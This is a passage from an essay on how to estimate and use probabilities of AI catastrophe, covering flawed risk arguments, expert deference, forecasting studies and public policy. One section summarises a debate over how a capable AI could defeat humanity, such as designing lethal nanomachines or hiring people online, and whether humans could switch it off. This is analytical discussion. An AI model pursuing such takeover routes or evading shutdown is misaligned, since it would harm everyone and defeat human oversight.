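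Assuming that only one argument in 1,000 is flawed is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Even hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases.

A mechanistic argument can be flawed in its calculation, in its model of the particular case, or in the theory behind it. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left the contribution of one form of lithium out of their model. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old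 by assuming that it had no internal source of heat, before anyone had discovered radioactivity.

Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in New York State, physicists estimated that the chance of it creating a planet-destroying form of matter was below two in a billion per year. They reasoned partly that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this reasoning. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival would look the same to them whether such disasters were common or rare. They repaired the argument and got an even lower estimate, less than one in a trillion per year. The conclusion held up, but the original analysis had about 30 steps, and an error rate of one in 10,000 per step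 would give it a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

A second argument that doesn't depend on the first can reduce this problem. When CERN opened the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. If they didn't evaporate, they would be unable to shed their electric charge, so cosmic rays striking the Earth would already have made black holes that stayed inside it, yet the Earth has survived. If both arguments failed, any black hole that grew dangerously fast would already have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to be wrong for the danger to be real. Even so, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)* objects to one of these physicists citing probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, because the chance that the whole assessment is mistaken must be far higher.

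The formula is awkward for people who accept only explained numbers, because it needs the risk that remains if an argument is wrong, and that same argument can't supply it. Ord and colleagues admit that this risk is the hardest term to estimate and that nobody has much idea what value to give it for the collider. The value chosen is an unexplained judgement, and it determines almost the entire answer when the report's own figure is tiny. The next table keeps the report's figure of one in a billion and the one in 1,000 chance of a flaw.

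| Risk if the report is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |

The same reasoning limits how far anyone can trust Thorstad's 0.00002%. A reader who thinks there is a 1% chance that Thorstad's view contains a serious mistake, and who would put the risk at 5% if it did, should end at about 0.05%, or 2,500 times Thorstad's figure. Carlsmith's 5% is much less sensitive to possible mistakes. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that Carlsmith's whole argument is misconceived, and who would put the risk between 0.1% and 10% if it were, ends between about 2.5% and 7.5%. Extremely high estimates have the same weakness as extremely low ones, because correcting almost any mistake in the argument for them would lower the number.

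### The Space Shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while the working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA would expect to lose one shuttle in almost three centuries of daily launches.

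NASA's managers had a more detailed derivation of the shuttle's risk than its engineers did. In his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* Feynman describes a document that listed the parts of the main engine and gave each a tiny chance of failure, such as one in ten million for a burst pipe. He thought somebody had chosen the figures so that they would add up to 1 in 100,000. When he asked three engineers about the same engine, they wrote figures between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300 on slips of paper. Earlier rocket flights were also a good reference class, and 121 of about 2,900 had failed, or roughly 1 in 25. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, but carrying a crew only makes safety more important and isn't evidence that a rocket is safe.

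NASA flew the space shuttles 135 times and lost two of them, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, which is about 1 loss in 68 flights. If the risk was the same on every flight, two losses in 135 flights are about 260,000 times as likely with a risk of 1 in 100 per flight as with a risk of 1 in 100,000.

Near the end of the programme, however, NASA analysts used a detailed model and 30 years of experience to reconstruct how the risk had changed. They concluded that it had fallen from about 1 in 10 on the early flights to about 1 in 90 by the end. The engineers' estimate was much better than the managers', but it was therefore still about ten times too low when Feynman collected it. At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, the 24 flights before Challenger's last had only an 8% chance of all returning safely.

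The later model was as mechanistic as the managers' list, but it was better because its builders knew about failures that the flights had revealed, including the ones that destroyed two shuttles. An engineer who has seen many things go wrong can allow for kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, which a list of parts can't include.

The night before the Challenger launch, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that cold weather would stiffen the rubber seals between the boosters' segments and let hot gas escape. They could not say how likely this was, and their managers overruled them. *Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)* compares them with people who now warn about AI, and notes that Boisjoly had no large statistical trials to rely on either. The comparison is fair but limited. People remember Boisjoly's warning because it came true, and judging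 how much weight such warnings deserve would also require counting those that did not.

### A mechanism that misled doctors

In the 1980s many doctors treated extra heartbeats in heart attack survivors with drugs that suppressed the beats. Patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, so the doctors reasoned that the drugs should prevent deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. Its organisers first gave each patient a drug and enrolled only those whose extra beats it reduced. They then gave 755 of these patients encainide or flecainide and 743 a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on the placebo, so the treatment had more than doubled the death rate.

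This mechanism had better evidence behind it than any threat model for AI. Doctors had measured the link between extra beats and death in large groups of patients, and the organisers had confirmed that the drug affected the beats in every person they enrolled. But they lacked evidence that suppressing the beats would make patients safer. The beats may have been mostly a sign of a damaged heart, and the drugs could themselves set off fatal rhythms, which the simple argument had left out. Researchers had to count deaths to discover this, because checking the argument's steps more carefully would not have revealed it.

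We can't run a trial that counts extinctions, so we can't test a mechanistic argument about extinction the way a trial tested this one and showed it was wrong. That is a reason to be cautious about reassuring mechanistic arguments as well as alarming ones. "We will notice the problem and switch it off" is also a mechanistic argument, and it could be wrong because of something it leaves out.

### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

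Sceptics often ask exactly how an AI system would defeat humanity. A common reply is that a chess program will beat the world champion with moves that nobody can predict, since anyone who could predict them would play as well as it does. On this view, nobody could describe the AI system's path to victory in advance, even if the danger were real.

The prediction about chess is sound, but it isn't free of evidence. Players have met strong programs in thousands of games, and rating systems turn such results into forecasts. Under the standard formula, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score on average

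1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. We also know that the program is trying to win, because its programmers built it to. Both sides start with the same pieces, and chess is a game in which the better player nearly always wins.

The prediction weakens if any of these conditions changes. A chess program that starts without its queen and both rooks should lose to a decent club player. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can draw against any opponent, however intelligent.

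AI risk meets some of these conditions better than others. Researchers can measure how AI systems compare with people at programming, persuasion or biology, and in some fields the systems already do better. But there is no equivalent of a chess rating for the ability to take over the world. The chess analogy also assumes that a system would act against humanity, which is the question Carlsmith's third and fourth premises address.

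Carlsmith and Soares also disagree about how much an AI's starting position matters. Carlsmith notes that an AI that can beat the best individual workers can't necessarily beat large organisations that have the best technology, including AI systems that do what people want. Soares thinks this matters little, because thinking is the main thing any takeover would require. He thinks a sufficiently capable system could design microscopic machines that kill everyone, and could hire people online to do the physical work. Carlsmith replied that such scenarios are harder to construct without nanotechnology, engineered germs or unlimited hacking, but added that the largest danger may well be something nobody has thought of.

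Readers can therefore reasonably demand evidence that ability decides this kind of contest, that the system's advantage is large enough to outweigh the advantages people start with, and that the system would be trying to win. Demanding the exact path by which it would win is asking too much.

Failing to find a path to an outcome can still be evidence against it, depending on how well the person could search. A beginner who can't see how a grandmaster will win learns nothing from that, because they wouldn't see a winning line even if there were one. In noughts and crosses, failing to find a way to beat careful play is strong evidence that none exists, because a person can check every line. Biologists who look for a way to kill everyone with a virus and find none are somewhere in between. Their failure should lower the estimate for that route, but it is much weaker evidence about routes through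 technologies that don't exist yet.

### A threat model with a test attached

A more specific threat model can make part of a forecast testable within months. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for biological weapons in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 biology and biosecurity specialists and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and then how their estimates would change if AI reached certain levels of ability.

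One of those levels was a score on a test of practical virology, the troubleshooting needed when an experiment fails. The reasoning was that many people who might want to grow a dangerous virus lack the skill, and an AI adviser could make up for it. The median specialist put the yearly risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if an AI system matched a team of top virologists on the test.

Most participants thought this would not happen until 2030 or later, but OpenAI's o3 model appeared to have done it by April 2025, within months of their answers.

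The forecast of the date was therefore badly wrong, which nobody would have discovered if the specialists had given only a yearly risk. Anyone who had forecast a 1.5% risk if the ability arrived now also had to adopt that figure or explain what had changed. They could argue that answering questions about experiments is different from carrying them out, or that 1.5% was meant for a world in which the ability arrived later and alongside other advances. These explanations may be right, and other people can examine them.

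In the study, the specialists' median estimate fell back to 0.4% when they assumed that companies that make DNA to order had to screen their customers and that AI developers kept their models closed and hard to misuse. A government can't tell from an unexplained estimate of AI risk which safeguards would reduce that risk, or by how much.

The epidemic forecasts remain very hard to score. At 1.5% a year, there is an 86% chance of seeing no such epidemic in ten years, and at 0.3% a year the chance is 97%. A decade without one would favour the lower figure by only 1.13 to 1, while a single epidemic would favour the higher figure by nearly 5 to 1. The specialists also judged that the risk would increase fivefold without any data on how often AI advice turns a failed attempt into a successful one. An experiment could supply some of that data much sooner by giving novices harmless laboratory tasks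 that need similar skills and comparing those who have an AI adviser with those who don't.

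## Once the argument is known, does the expert's number still count?

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that "argument screens off authority". In his example, a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener who hears only the claims should trust the geologist far more. But if both then present full, equally good technical cases and the references check out, the geologist keeps at most a minor advantage.

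This doesn't work in reverse. Suppose one person gives a good argument about physics and another gives a bad one, and each says theirs is the best anyone could give. Learning that they have the same credentials doesn't make their claims equally believable.

### Conditional independence

Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry with a chain of causes. If a claim is true, there will tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments lead experts to believe it. A listener who knows only that an expert believes the claim can infer that there is probably a good argument for it, and so that the claim is probably true. A listener who already knows how good the argument is doesn't need to infer its quality from the expert's belief.

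Two things are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one of them doesn't change the probability of the other. Suppose a sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90% of the time that it runs and never otherwise. Someone who knows only that it is night should give a slippery pavement a 9% chance. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, whether or not it is night. Yudkowsky's claim about experts has the same form:

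P(claim is true, given the argument and the expert's belief) = P(claim is true, given the argument).

Suppose a listener thinks a claim about some danger has a 10% chance of being true. A strong argument for the claim exists 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. An expert accepts the claim 90% of the time if the argument is strong and 10% of the time if it is weak.

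| What the listener knows | Expert's view unknown | Expert accepts the claim | Expert rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the argument | 10% | 24% | 4% |
| The argument is certainly strong | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| The argument seems strong, to a listener who judges such arguments correctly 70% of the time | 15% | 27% | 5% |

In the middle row, the expert's view makes no difference. In the last row, the listener has read the same argument and finds it strong, but the answer still changes by a factor of five depending on the expert's view. Most people who read about AI risk are like the listener in the last row, because they can follow a threat model but can't tell whether an expert would find a flaw in it.

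### What the expert leaves unsaid

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that the arguments people present are often only a small part of what convinced them. If so, the expert's number can show that the published argument leaves out some of their evidence. Suppose the argument would reasonably take someone from 1% to 5%, but the expert who wrote it says 20%. If the expert also started at 1% and weighs the argument the same way, the rest of their evidence must have multiplied their odds by almost five, and the listener can ask what that evidence is. But if the expert started with a higher prior, there may be no other evidence to find.

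An expert may also have looked for objections that the listener has never heard of. Suppose half of all arguments of a certain kind have a fatal flaw, and a specialist who looks for such flaws finds 80% of them. If the specialist still endorses the argument after looking, the chance that it is sound rises from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%. The listener needs the endorsement to learn this, because the argument reads the same whether or not anyone has checked it. An endorsement from an expert who never seriously looked for flaws provides no such evidence.

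Yudkowsky accepted that nobody can eliminate reliance on authority. A good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and judging a step in an argument may take intuitions from thirty years of experience. He still thought a strong argument could easily outweigh this advantage, and mentioned that he had found an algebraic mistake in a book by E. T. Jaynes, a physicist whose authority on probability he rated above his own.

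### Experts who know more and experts who reason better

The philosopher Ned Hall distinguished two kinds of expert in a 2004 paper on objective chance. A "database-expert" deserves deference for having more evidence than the listener, and an "analyst-expert" for being better at working out what a given body of evidence supports.

How you should defer to an expert depends on whether they have more evidence than you or are better at interpreting it. If a friend has seen everything you have about tomorrow's weather and also the radar, you can adopt their probability as it stands. If the friend is just better at interpreting weather data, and you have seen a storm warning that they haven't, you should tell them about it first and adopt the probability they give after taking it into account.

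Screening off works well for database-experts, who can hand over their evidence, but badly for analyst-experts, because a listener with the same evidence may still interpret it worse. An AI company employee who has seen unpublished test results is mainly a database-expert, while a superforecaster is mainly an analyst-expert.

In the 2023 collaboration, sceptics and people concerned about AI talked for eight weeks and hardly changed their views. They had plenty of time to share evidence, so unequal evidence probably explains only a small part of their remaining disagreement. If so, a listener choosing between them has to decide whose priors and reasoning are better, and one side's greater knowledge of AI doesn't settle that.

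### Should an authority's belief replace one's own reasons?

Linda Zagzebski takes nearly the opposite view to Yudkowsky in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argues that if a person has good grounds to think they will be right more often by believing what an authority believes than by working things out alone, the authority's belief should replace their own reasons about the question, not just be added to them.

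Zagzebski adapted this from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who gave the example of two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator bases the decision on each side's reasons. If the parties then weighed the decision against those same reasons, they would count the reasons twice.

Track records provide another argument for deference. Suppose an authority answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a listener answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 34 questions in 100, and the authority is right on 27 of those. A listener who always defers gets 90 right, while one who overrules the authority on a random half of the disagreements gets 80.

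The same numbers also support Zagzebski's critics. When the listener independently reaches the authority's answer, the chance that it is correct is 0.63/(0.63 + 0.03), or 95%. When the listener disagrees, the chance that the authority is correct falls to 79%. Someone who had discarded their own reasons would say 90% in both cases. They would give the right answer just as often but misjudge how much to rely on it, which matters a great deal when the question is itself about a probability.

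Jennifer Lackey, one of these critics, points out that listeners who have set aside their own reasons have no basis for objecting when an authority says something monstrous. A defender can answer that such a person is no longer an authority, but listeners need some reasons of their own to recognize that. Lackey recommends treating experts as advisers, whose opinions are evidence to weigh alongside other evidence. For example, a patient should usually defer to a surgeon about whether to operate on a knee, but should rely on their own sensations to identify which knee hurts.

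Zagzebski's view is of little help with AI risk because it applies only when the listener has good grounds to think that deferring will make them right more often. Nobody has a track record of predicting extinction, and the people who might count as authorities give estimates from well below 1% to almost 100%.

### When equally good judges disagree

Suppose two researchers have read the same arguments and respect each other's judgement, but one puts the risk at 2% and the other at 30%. Adam Elga argued in a 2007 paper that each should give the other's view as much weight as they would have given it before thinking the question through. If each had thought the other as likely as themselves to judge it well, they should now give both views equal weight. A plain average would put them both at 16%.

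Elga argues for this by imagining that you and a friend watch a series of races and judge which of two horses wins each one. If you trusted your own judgment over your friend's whenever you disagreed, after many disagreements you could conclude that you were the better judge. That would be absurd, because your only evidence would be the disagreements.

Thomas Kelly objects that Elga's rule ignores what the evidence supports. If the evidence supports 2%, the first researcher was right, and it is strange that both researchers should be equally obliged to move to 16%. Kelly also objects that the rule makes it too easy to reach a reasonable estimate. If both researchers had misread the evidence and said 30% and 50%, splitting the difference would make 40% reasonable for each of them, even though nothing in the evidence supports it. In 2005 Kelly argued that someone who has judged the shared evidence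 correctly needn't move at all. By 2010 he held that the opinions of equally good judges are some evidence, and that people should weigh them together with the original evidence.

Kelly may be right about what makes a belief reasonable, but his view is hard to use during a disagreement, because both researchers feel that they have judged the evidence correctly and neither can tell who has. Elga's rule is easier to follow, but only for people who count each other as equals. He accepted that people who disagree about something like abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so each has reason to think the other's judgement is worse. The same is true of AI risk, where the two sides disagree about how far to trust long theoretical arguments, how hard it is to control AI systems and how well governments would respond. So the rule requires much less compromise in the AI debate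 than it seems to, and anyone can avoid compromising by deciding that their opponents aren't their equals.

Kelly agrees that when many people reach the same conclusion independently, their opinions can outweigh the listener's own reading of the evidence. For AI risk, it is hard to know how many of the opinions are independent.

### Hinton's two numbers

Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20%, one of the most widely quoted p(doom) figures, is lower than his own assessment of the risk. Answering questions from METR, the organisation that tests AI systems, in June 2024, he put the risk at "more than 50 percent". *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, quotes that figure. Hinton explained that he doesn't usually give it because other people think the risk is lower. Taking into account the opinions of everybody he knows, he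 thought 10% to 20% was plausible.

This is sensible for one person to do, and Elga would probably approve. But it means the number he gives in public already combines a few people's opinions, and we don't know whose they are or how he weighted them. The number also has more than one purpose. In an October 2026 interview with *The Guardian*, he said that he wasn't making a prediction and gave a number only to convey that the risk is serious, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026).

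A month earlier, the BBC had asked Hinton about an Anthropic researcher's estimate that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) reports that he thought 10% was not unreasonable and 1% would be foolish, and added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. If the people whose opinions Hinton takes into account include researchers at AI companies, his answer may partly have repeated their opinion, though viewers could easily have taken it as a second expert confirming the first.

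### Counting the same opinion twice

Double counting means treating one piece of evidence as if it were two. Suppose five researchers assess a risk independently, and one concludes 50% while the other four each conclude 5%. Their average is 14%. Out of modesty, the first researcher takes the others' estimates into account and reports 14%, while they still report 5%. A journalist who averages the five reports gets 6.8%.

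The journalist has counted the four lower opinions twice, once directly and once inside the first researcher's report. Each now has a weight of 24%, and the first researcher's own assessment has 4% instead of 20%. If that researcher noticed something the others missed, the average barely reflects it.

If all five are modest, all five report 14%. The average is then correct, but the agreement is misleading, because it looks as if five separate investigations had reached the same result. Someone who thought so might extremize the figure, which would turn 14% into 40% with a prior of 1% and an exponent of 1.5. Now suppose twenty newcomers with no evidence of their own adopt the 14% figure. A survey would find 25 people at 14%, although only five had assessed the risk.

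A common remedy, especially among effective altruists, is to report two numbers. An *independent impression* is what a person would believe based on their own assessment of the evidence and arguments, without adjusting for others' disagreement. An *all-things-considered belief* includes that adjustment. Hinton's independent impression was more than 50%, and his all-things-considered belief was 10% to 20%. Anyone combining several people's estimates should ask for independent impressions, while someone who will hear from only one person, or who has to act on their own view, should use the all-things-considered belief. The 2022 tournament collected something close to independent impressions in its first stage, when participants forecast alone.

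The remedy separates the researchers' opinions, but those opinions may still rest on the same evidence. If all five learned an argument from the same book, each should include it in their own impression, and a mistake in it will affect all five. People also can't fully remove what they have absorbed from colleagues over the years. Still, giving the second number takes only a few words, and without it nobody could have known that Hinton's own assessment was so much higher than his public estimate.

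### How far to defer to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky has probably spent more time thinking about AI risk than anyone else, and by 2022 he was writing as though AI were virtually certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022) argues that people shouldn't give his estimate more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel, who put the risk in the low to middle single digits, was worried about deference cascades, in which people defer to others who are themselves deferring. (Yudkowsky doesn't ask for deference and has often warned against it.)

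Garfinkel based the case on six examples, including these:

- In 1999, at about 20, Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology no later than 2010, and thought it would lead to human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he pictured a small team with little computing power finding a few deep insights and producing an AI that rapidly transformed the world. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data, which Garfinkel thinks fits Hanson's side better. (Yudkowsky maintains that he came off better than Hanson.)
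- In the early 2010s he put the risk from AI at around 50%, on the basis of arguments that Garfinkel thinks had important gaps.

Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked", which limits what they can show. The post doesn't give the total number of bold predictions, and six failures would be a terrible record out of ten but might be an excellent one out of a hundred. Although the nanotechnology example is old, it is still informative because, like the current claim, it was an unusually confident forecast that a new technology would soon kill everyone. Garfinkel later maintained that the record suggests a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, but conceded that the post had not sufficiently supported its conclusion about how much to defer.

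Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. Most other researchers have no comparable list of errors because they never made big claims. Ngo also thought this way of judging people favours those who report all-things-considered beliefs. If Yudkowsky states his independent impressions while others state figures they have already moved towards the consensus, he will look more extreme even if his judgement is just as good.

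Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but still wanted to give his view a good deal of weight after correcting for that. How large the correction should be is unclear. Halving a probability of 99% gives about 50%, but halving its log odds gives 91%, and six hand-picked examples aren't enough to tell which is better. Ngo didn't think this mattered much, because he sees deference as mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously.

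Garfinkel replied that an unusually innovative thinker does not necessarily give unusually reliable probabilities. Most people in the discussion already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether it was nearer 5% or 99%.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, gave an example of a decision that depends on the answer. Preventing a pandemic from causing extinction matters only if AI doesn't cause extinction anyway. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the risk from AI at 99.99%, which would reduce the value of pandemic work to a ten-thousandth of what it would be if AI posed no risk. Shah's own estimate was below 50%, which would leave more than half the value. Others in the discussion guessed that Yudkowsky's all-things-considered estimate was nearer 95%, which would leave only a twentieth.

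Ngo suggested that a funder could divide its budget among worldviews instead of merging their probabilities. It would spend each share on the projects that matter most under that worldview, so it could fund some of the work Yudkowsky's view favours without cancelling all the work on pandemics. Shah thought this was reasonable, but noted that the funder still has to choose the shares. Cutting one worldview's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the budget, so it still matters how much weight Yudkowsky's judgement deserves.

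Another commenter disliked the focus on Yudkowsky's credibility and wanted people to engage with his arguments instead. Garfinkel roughly agreed for people who work on the subject, but not for everyone else. Someone with only ten hours to study the risks of nanotechnology might do best to spend most of them finding out what different people believe and how reliable they are, because ten hours isn't long enough to learn the chemistry.

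## When may a public decision rest on a number without a published explanation?

Someone with ten hours to study a risk can reasonably defer to whoever seems most reliable, because they are only deciding what to believe. A government decides for everybody, including people who think the expert is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that, for this reason, governments should not base policy on an unexplained probability.

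### What a government owes the people it restricts

Anyone can publish odds for the Kentucky Derby without giving reasons because readers can ignore them, but people can't ignore a law. Narayanan and Kapoor start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They give the example of restricting open AI models, which anybody can download and run. Some people and companies would lose a lot from the restriction and others nothing, and if the only justification were "an expert said 10%", those who lost would have no reasoning to accept or dispute.

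This argument is about legitimacy, so it applies even if the expert is right. But it doesn't always require an explanation the public can follow, because a good public record on similar questions also gives people something to check. When a mayor orders an evacuation before a hurricane, few residents understand the weather model, but anyone can look up how often such forecasts have been right. Extinction forecasts have no such record, so the public can judge them only by their explanations.

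Narayanan and Kapoor apply the principle less strictly when the stakes are lower. For example, they would let forecasts of AI milestones guide preparations for economic disruption. They also praise the 2022 tournament for publishing its forecasters' reasons, although they distrust its numbers, and they think policymakers should ignore surveys that report only an average.

Defenders of forecasting reply that officials who refuse to state a probability still rely on one, and that keeping it vague makes them harder to hold accountable. "A serious risk" can mean 5% to one minister and 50% to another. A stated number also lets the public see when an official's view changes, and who was wrong. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance. Their estimate was 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Newspapers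 were still publishing articles that month that confidently predicted no invasion.

That is a real advantage, but it came from a question whose answer was known within three months. Nobody can hold an official to a probability of extinction in the same way. The accountability argument is much stronger for forecasts of a policy's effects in its first two years. Numbers can also be vague in practice. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI catastrophe at only 15%, which Narayanan and Kapoor say is about a thousand times too high for that label.

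### Does the burden of proof fall on those who want restrictions?

In a note to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the burden of evidence is asymmetric because people are using high estimates to argue for restrictions. In their view, those people must answer the charge that forecasters overstate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside the reasons forecasters might understate it.

Other areas of law often put the burden of proof on the party creating the risk. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, because the medicine could expose people to a danger they can't easily judge or avoid. An AI developer may be exposing people to such a danger without their agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that regulators have seen many unsafe medicines, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. The right rule therefore depends partly on how plausible the danger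 is, and the two sides disagree about that.

A decision not to act can also depend on an estimate that nobody has stated. Suppose a restriction would cost $10 billion and would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth. It pays for itself if

*p* × 0.1 × $10 trillion > $10 billion,

which means if the probability *p* of the disaster is above 1%. A government that accepts the other figures and rejects the restriction on grounds of cost is acting as if the risk were below 1%. It owes the people exposed to the disaster a reason for that number, just as it would owe the restricted companies a reason for a higher one.

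The government might instead reject the restriction because it wouldn't work. Narayanan and Kapoor take that view in their essay, and say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. One reader objected that anyone who finds forecasts of existential risk so unreliable can't be confident in this claim either. The reader is right that the claim needs its own argument, which Narayanan and Kapoor leave to a later essay.

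Another reader pointed out that p(doom) is the wrong quantity for this calculation. A government needs to know how much its policy would change the risk, but p(doom) is a single overall probability that already includes the forecaster's guess about what governments will do. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth and everyone was sure that people would deflect it, the probability of impact would be close to zero, even though people would still need to deflect it.

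Some policies are justified under very different estimates of the risk. Suppose a rule that makes companies report accidents costs $10 million and cuts the chance of the same disaster by a hundredth. It pays for itself if that chance is above 0.01%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 5% would disagree about the restriction but could both support the reporting rule. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of this kind, which help even if the risk is negligible. The first reader wanted to add that such policies should also be adequate if the risk is high, which a reporting rule alone probably wouldn't be.

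### Two risks of 10% that need different decisions

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser distinguish an event's probability from the confidence behind the estimate. They divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people differ, and how far new information could move the estimate. In a survey experiment published in 2018, they found that each part separately affected how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions.

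New information may be worth waiting for. Suppose two food additives each have a 10% chance of being toxic. Selling a toxic one would do €100 million of harm, and banning either one for good would cost €20 million. A temporary ban costs €1 million a month. No available test would improve the estimate for additive A, but a one-month test would show whether additive B is toxic.

| Choice | Expected cost, additive A | Expected cost, additive B |
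|---|---|---|
| Allow it now | €10 million | €10 million |
| Ban it for good | €20 million | €20 million |
| Ban it for a month, then decide | €11 million | €3 million |

For B, the last figure is €1 million for the month plus a 10% chance of paying for the permanent ban. So the regulator should allow A and suspend B, even though both risks are 10%. If it had to choose immediately and permanently, only the probability would matter to the expected cost.

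A wide range of opinion is a different problem. In 2011 Barack Obama's advisers gave probabilities from about 40% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular compound in Pakistan. Obama treated the odds as 50-50 and ordered the raid, which he could do without persuading every adviser. But a legislature that has to justify a law to the public has a harder time doing so when informed people differ that much, even if it would settle on the same average.

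Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction forecasts do poorly on the first two parts of confidence, because they lack a sound basis in evidence and opinion about them varies enormously. Results on the third part are mixed. In the 2023 collaboration, answering one of the best questions the participants could think of would have closed only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. But biosecurity specialists said that one test result would raise their estimate of a deadly epidemic fivefold. Waiting for evidence makes more sense when it could change an estimate that much, provided that someone is collecting it and it would arrive before the harm. A government can't tell from the number alone whether it faces that kind of risk.

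### What established institutions require

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, reports probability and confidence separately. Its 2010 guidance to authors, which it still followed in its sixth assessment, defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on the evidence and how far it agrees. The guidance also requires a traceable account, which describes the evidence and how it led to the conclusion.

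In 2021, for example, the panel judged with high confidence that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would likely warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C in the long run. The report shows what the physics of clouds and ice, the warming since the nineteenth century, and ancient climates each contribute to that range. A reader who distrusts the evidence from ancient climates can see how much it affects the range.

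US intelligence analysts must also explain their judgments. A 2015 directive, ICD 203, requires them to describe the quality of their sources, separate information from assumptions, and consider alternative explanations. It defines "likely" as 55% to 80%, which differs from the IPCC's definition. It also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Officials with a security clearance can read the reasoning, while the public may see a few sentences or nothing.

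The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the makers of the most advanced models to describe how serious harm could come about and to estimate its probability and severity, in words or numbers. The full report goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most. The code requires "state of the art" methods for modelling risk, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that it doesn't define these methods and that experts have no consensus on what they are. A company could therefore meet the requirement with a rather thin explanation.

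None of these institutions considers a number sufficient without an explanation. They differ on who can read the explanation, and only the climate reports make all of it public.

### A threat model with experts' numbers in it

Engineers have long estimated risk by mapping the steps that lead to an accident and asking specialists for the probabilities that data cannot supply. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to AI. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step in a threat model himself, whereas Murray and colleagues ask a panel of experts and tie the answers to tests of what AI systems can do.

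For a cyberattack, the expected yearly damage is the number of attackers × attempts per attacker × the chance that an attempt succeeds × the damage per success. Suppose 100 gangs each make five attempts a year, a tenth of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises the number of gangs and the attempts per gang by 20% each, the chance of success by 50% and the damage per success by 10%, the total rises to about $119 million. Someone who thinks that is too high can say which of the four increases they reject.

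The modellers first estimate the risk without AI, using past incidents where they can. They then ask experts to imagine an AI system that can solve a given test problem but usually fails at anything harder, and to estimate how much it would change each figure. The experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. They discuss their answers and can revise them. A computer then repeatedly picks one expert, draws values from that expert's ranges and combines them, producing a spread of possible totals.

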